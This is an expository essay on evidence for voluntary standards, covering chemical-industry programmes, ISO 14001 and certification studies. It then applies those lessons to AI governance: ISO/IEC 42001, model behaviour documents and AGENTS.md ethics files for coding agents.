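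King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then scored each plant on the gap between its actual emissions and the estimated norm for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. They then averaged the scores of each firm's plants.

Members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores, a small gap given that the yearly change had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a model that compared each firm with its own past. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

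The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so many members polluted much less than before they joined. Without a comparison with non-members, the programme would have looked like a success. But after 1990 the yearly rate at which firms cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. One explanation King and Lenox suggest is that the programme drew campaigners' and regulators' attention to the firms outside it.

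Later estimates, which cover 1988 to 2001 and adjust for the kind of firm that joined, are more mixed. Members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, the same procedures worked better where the company had its own reasons to follow them.

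The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. On pollution, this comes close to the charge that a standard serves as cover, because members looked better without cleaning up faster than anyone else. The charge is weaker on accidents, since outsiders may have been right to worry less about members.

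When critics raised the pollution findings in 2002, Terry Yosie, a spokesman for Responsible Care, replied that the programme had since replaced its codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that he also pointed out that a world summit on sustainable development had just recognised Responsible Care as one of the leading initiatives of its kind worldwide. This recognition was evidence of the programme's reputation, but it did not show that emissions had fallen.

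### Who chooses to adopt

Any comparison between firms that adopt a standard and firms that don't can mislead, because firms decide for themselves whether to adopt. Suppose that 50 careful plants cut their emissions by 6 per cent a year, 50 careless ones cut theirs by 2 per cent, and certification has no effect. If 40 of the careful plants and 10 of the careless ones get certified, the certified group will cut emissions by an average of 5.2 per cent a year and the rest by 2.8 per cent. Because of this selection bias, certification would appear to nearly double the rate at which plants cut emissions.

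Self-selection can also make a useful standard look useless. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Such companies had more to gain from the association's advice and reputation. With ISO 14001, the plants most likely to seek certification had middling records of complying with the law. A plant that had broken air-pollution rules about half the time had a 1.8 per cent predicted chance of certification, compared with about 1 per cent for plants that had always or never broken them.

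Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing a firm with its own past, which removes the effect of any differences between firms that stay the same over time. They can also look for something that makes a firm more likely to adopt the standard but does not otherwise affect the outcome. When a scheme's rules change, they can check whether outcomes for members then diverge from those for non-members. Each method relies on assumptions that researchers cannot fully confirm from the data.

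### ISO 14001

ISO published ISO 14001, its standard for environmental management systems, in 1996. A plant that adopts it has to review its environmental practices, plan improvements and decide who is responsible for them. It differs from Responsible Care in the 1990s mainly because of the audit. Firms may declare their own conformity, but ISO encourages them to hire an outside auditor, and certified plants face an audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant in 2000. The standard sets no emission limits, and a plant with a poor legal record can be certified if it commits to doing better.

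In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. Their sample contained 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent violating air-pollution rules by about 25 days a year.

Most of that figure comes from the adjustment for selection bias. On average, certified plants were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and other plants 12.5 per cent, a difference of only about four days a year. The adjustment partly assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not how much a plant may emit. They also got similar results without the assumption.

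The outcome measure may also be biased, because regulators decide whether a plant is in breach. All nine regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of commitment, and one called it the "gold standard". An inspector who thinks well of certified plants may be slower to declare a violation.

Emissions data avoid this problem. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 plants to see whether a standard with weak monitoring and penalties could still reduce pollution. It found that certified plants cut their emissions more than the others did. Outside audits may explain why this result differs from the one for Responsible Care.

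Certified plants as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance, but they varied widely in how seriously they took the standard. Those that put its requirements into practice performed better than uncertified plants, while those that implemented it poorly did no better. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of plant it is buying from. The comparison also does not prove that thorough implementation caused the better results, since a well-run plant would probably both pollute less and take an audit seriously.

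Newer studies have not settled whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and found a significant reduction in toxic releases among the heaviest-polluting tenth. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, still described the effect of voluntary programmes on their members' pollution as debated, eight years after their original papers. ISO 14001 probably helps some plants, but certification does not reliably show which ones.

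### Adding an auditor

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care had failed because nobody outside the industry checked on its members. They contrasted it with the American nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry but able to judge a firm's performance.

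Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which allowed a partial test of this idea. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

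These results are disappointing for anyone who expects audits to make a standard change what companies do. Certification may still have had a small effect that was hidden by large year-to-year variation in the data. One simple explanation is that an outside check adds little when what it checks is only loosely connected to the harm. The new system was still a management system, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing emissions without confirming that emissions fell.

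King has since identified features that successful schemes share, including pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum where members can revise the rules. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Later evidence on emissions and accidents suggests that this credit was premature.

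Legal pressure seems to make more difference. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. These laws resemble a process standard but were mandatory. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and reports a measurable improvement in environmental performance. Selection bias is less of a worry because individual plants did not volunteer, although states that pass such laws may differ from those that don't.

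Customers can also press firms to follow the standards they adopt. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. The firms' own capabilities also mattered. A certificate was therefore a better sign of actual compliance when the customer was likely to check.

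| Scheme | What backed it up | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Self-assessment and pressure from other members | No faster improvement than among non-members, and possibly slower |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Mandatory outside certification | No discernible change |
| ISO 14001 | Outside audits and, for some firms, demanding customers | Mixed, with better results where plants implemented it thoroughly |
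| Planning laws in 14 states | State law | Measurable improvement |

The pattern supports the view that standards constrain firms mainly when a law or a buyer enforces them. It also suggests that process requirements are more effective than their harshest critics think, because the state laws made a difference by requiring plants to plan. That is mildly encouraging for EN 18286, the European standard for quality management in AI companies, which will be backed by a legal duty.

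All this research depended on public data. King and Lenox point out that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many others. Public data also lets neighbours, journalists and campaigners put pressure on a plant without waiting for a regulator.

### An ethics code tested on software developers

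Software has no equivalent of the toxic release figures, but researchers can test whether ethical guidance changes what developers say they would do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society that had just updated its code for the first time since 1992.

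In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem. The researchers told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

Because the researchers chose who received the instruction, the experiment avoids the selection bias that is a concern in the factory studies. But people may answer a scenario differently from how they behave at work, and 168 participants are too few to rule out a small effect. The experiment also tested a much lighter intervention than IEEE 7000, which has a team spend weeks interviewing stakeholders and writing requirements. The result is good evidence against expecting much from a code that developers only read, but it is weak evidence about a procedure that becomes part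 of their job.

Evidence on such procedures is harder to get. Wong points out that researchers often evaluate ethics tools for usability in a laboratory or classroom, where participants face no deadline or pressure from a manager to ship the product. He suggests that researchers pay more attention to processes that companies already run, such as privacy and security reviews. Unlike a developer with a well-designed worksheet, a reviewer in these processes may be able to delay a launch.

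### What an AI company's certificate covers

Several leading AI companies have obtained certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four of its services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

These certificates cover how a company manages AI, not how often a model gives wrong advice. Each has a stated scope, so a company can have one service certified and leave out another.

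Like ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary, audited standard that sets no level of performance. If the comparison holds, some companies will use ISO/IEC 42001 to find and fix problems, others will do the minimum, and both groups will receive the same certificate.

To find out whether certified companies have fewer incidents, a researcher would need all developers to report the same kinds of incident in the same way. Otherwise, a certified AI company with a good reporting system could seem to have more incidents because it reports more of them. King and Lenox had a similar worry about members of Responsible Care, who might have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more accurately. The researcher would also have to allow for how many people use each product, since a popular chatbot will be involved in more incidents than an obscure one.

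The small number of leading developers is an even bigger obstacle. Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified plants with more than 3,500 others. If a dozen companies build the most advanced models and most of them are certified, very few are left for comparison. Makers of ordinary business software would be better to study, because there are thousands of them and many will never seek a certificate. A researcher could also compare a company's products before and after certification, but the company will probably have replaced its models in the meantime.

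### The documents that shape a model's behaviour

A management standard can affect a model's answers only indirectly, through the people who build the model. Companies also write documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both deal with questions such as what a model should do when a user's request could harm someone else, and how much weight it should give to instructions from different people.

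These documents can affect a model's behaviour directly because the companies use them in training, although training is imperfect and a model may still depart from the text. ISO/IEC 42001 affects products much less directly. Under it, a company could adopt almost any policy on, say, medical advice as long as it managed the risks.

| Document | Who writes it | Whose conduct it describes | What it takes to change it |
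|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts and national bodies | The organisation's | Drafts and ballots, usually over years |
| Model Spec, Claude's constitution | The company | The model's | A decision by the company |
| Instructions in a software project | The project's developers | The coding agent's | An edit to a file |

None of the main consensus standards for ethical AI specifies what a model should say to a user. IEEE 7001 comes closest, because it requires a system at one of its middle levels to explain its last action when asked, but this covers only one feature. Standards bodies would find it hard to go much further. A standard that takes five years to write cannot keep up with models that change every few months, and agreeing on how a chatbot should discuss abortion or war would be at least as hard as agreeing on a measure of fairness.

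The companies have drawn on outside sources, though not mainly on engineering standards. When Anthropic published an early version of its constitution in 2023, it listed among its sources the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from the AI company DeepMind. The democratic authority of these sources ranges from none to far more than that of a standards committee, but in every case Anthropic chose what to include.

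Outsiders can test whether a model follows a published behaviour document, which is an advantage over a management certificate. If one rule is that the model should not flatter users, anyone with access can show it 500 bad business plans and count how often it praises them. In this respect the document works more like a performance standard. But the company sets its own standard, as the bank does when it chooses its own limit for unfairness, so the company can make a model conform by deleting the rule the model breaks.

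Standards bodies could define how many test conversations an assessor needs, how to write them so that the model doesn't recognise them as tests, and how to score the answers. Two laboratories could then check the same promise and get comparable results, and the standards bodies wouldn't have to choose the values.

### Ethical rules in software projects

Developers who use AI agents to write software add their own rules. Many put them in a file called AGENTS.md, which contains an agent's instructions for a particular project. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. Most of the instructions concern matters like how to build the program, but some are about values.

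Treude and colleagues inspected 25 projects and picked six as illustrations. In one project's file, the developers tell the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", including keeping a human in the loop and being transparent. In a second project's file, the developers list test names such as John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and tell the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different outcomes. The agent can act on the second instruction and a reviewer can check whether it did, but the first is too vague for either. ISO's drafting rules make the same distinction between requirements, so the second project's developers had, without a committee, in effect written a small performance standard for fairness.

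The files also show how much values differ from project to project. The home-automation project Home Assistant asks for objective, non-discriminatory language that non-native speakers of English can follow. Another project tells the agent to avoid moral lectures and unsolicited opinions. The six examples were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common such rules are. Treude and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 2,303 files in which even security requirements were rare.

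It is also unclear whether agents follow the file. Treude and colleagues propose giving agents the same tasks with and without it and comparing the results, much as McNamara and colleagues did with human developers. Agents may do better than people did, because the project can supply the file every time an agent starts work, whereas a developer may read a code of ethics once and forget it. But a vague instruction such as "be ethical" could still have little effect, however often an agent reads it, because it does not specify what to do differently.

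The experiment would cost far less than following 3,606 factories for ten years. Researchers could run one agent on hundreds of identical tasks and assign the instructions at random, so that careful developers could not choose to be in the group that receives them. Before a committee votes on a clause from IEEE 7003 or ISO's bias specification, researchers could give the draft to some agents or development teams at random and measure the bias in the software that those with and without it produce.
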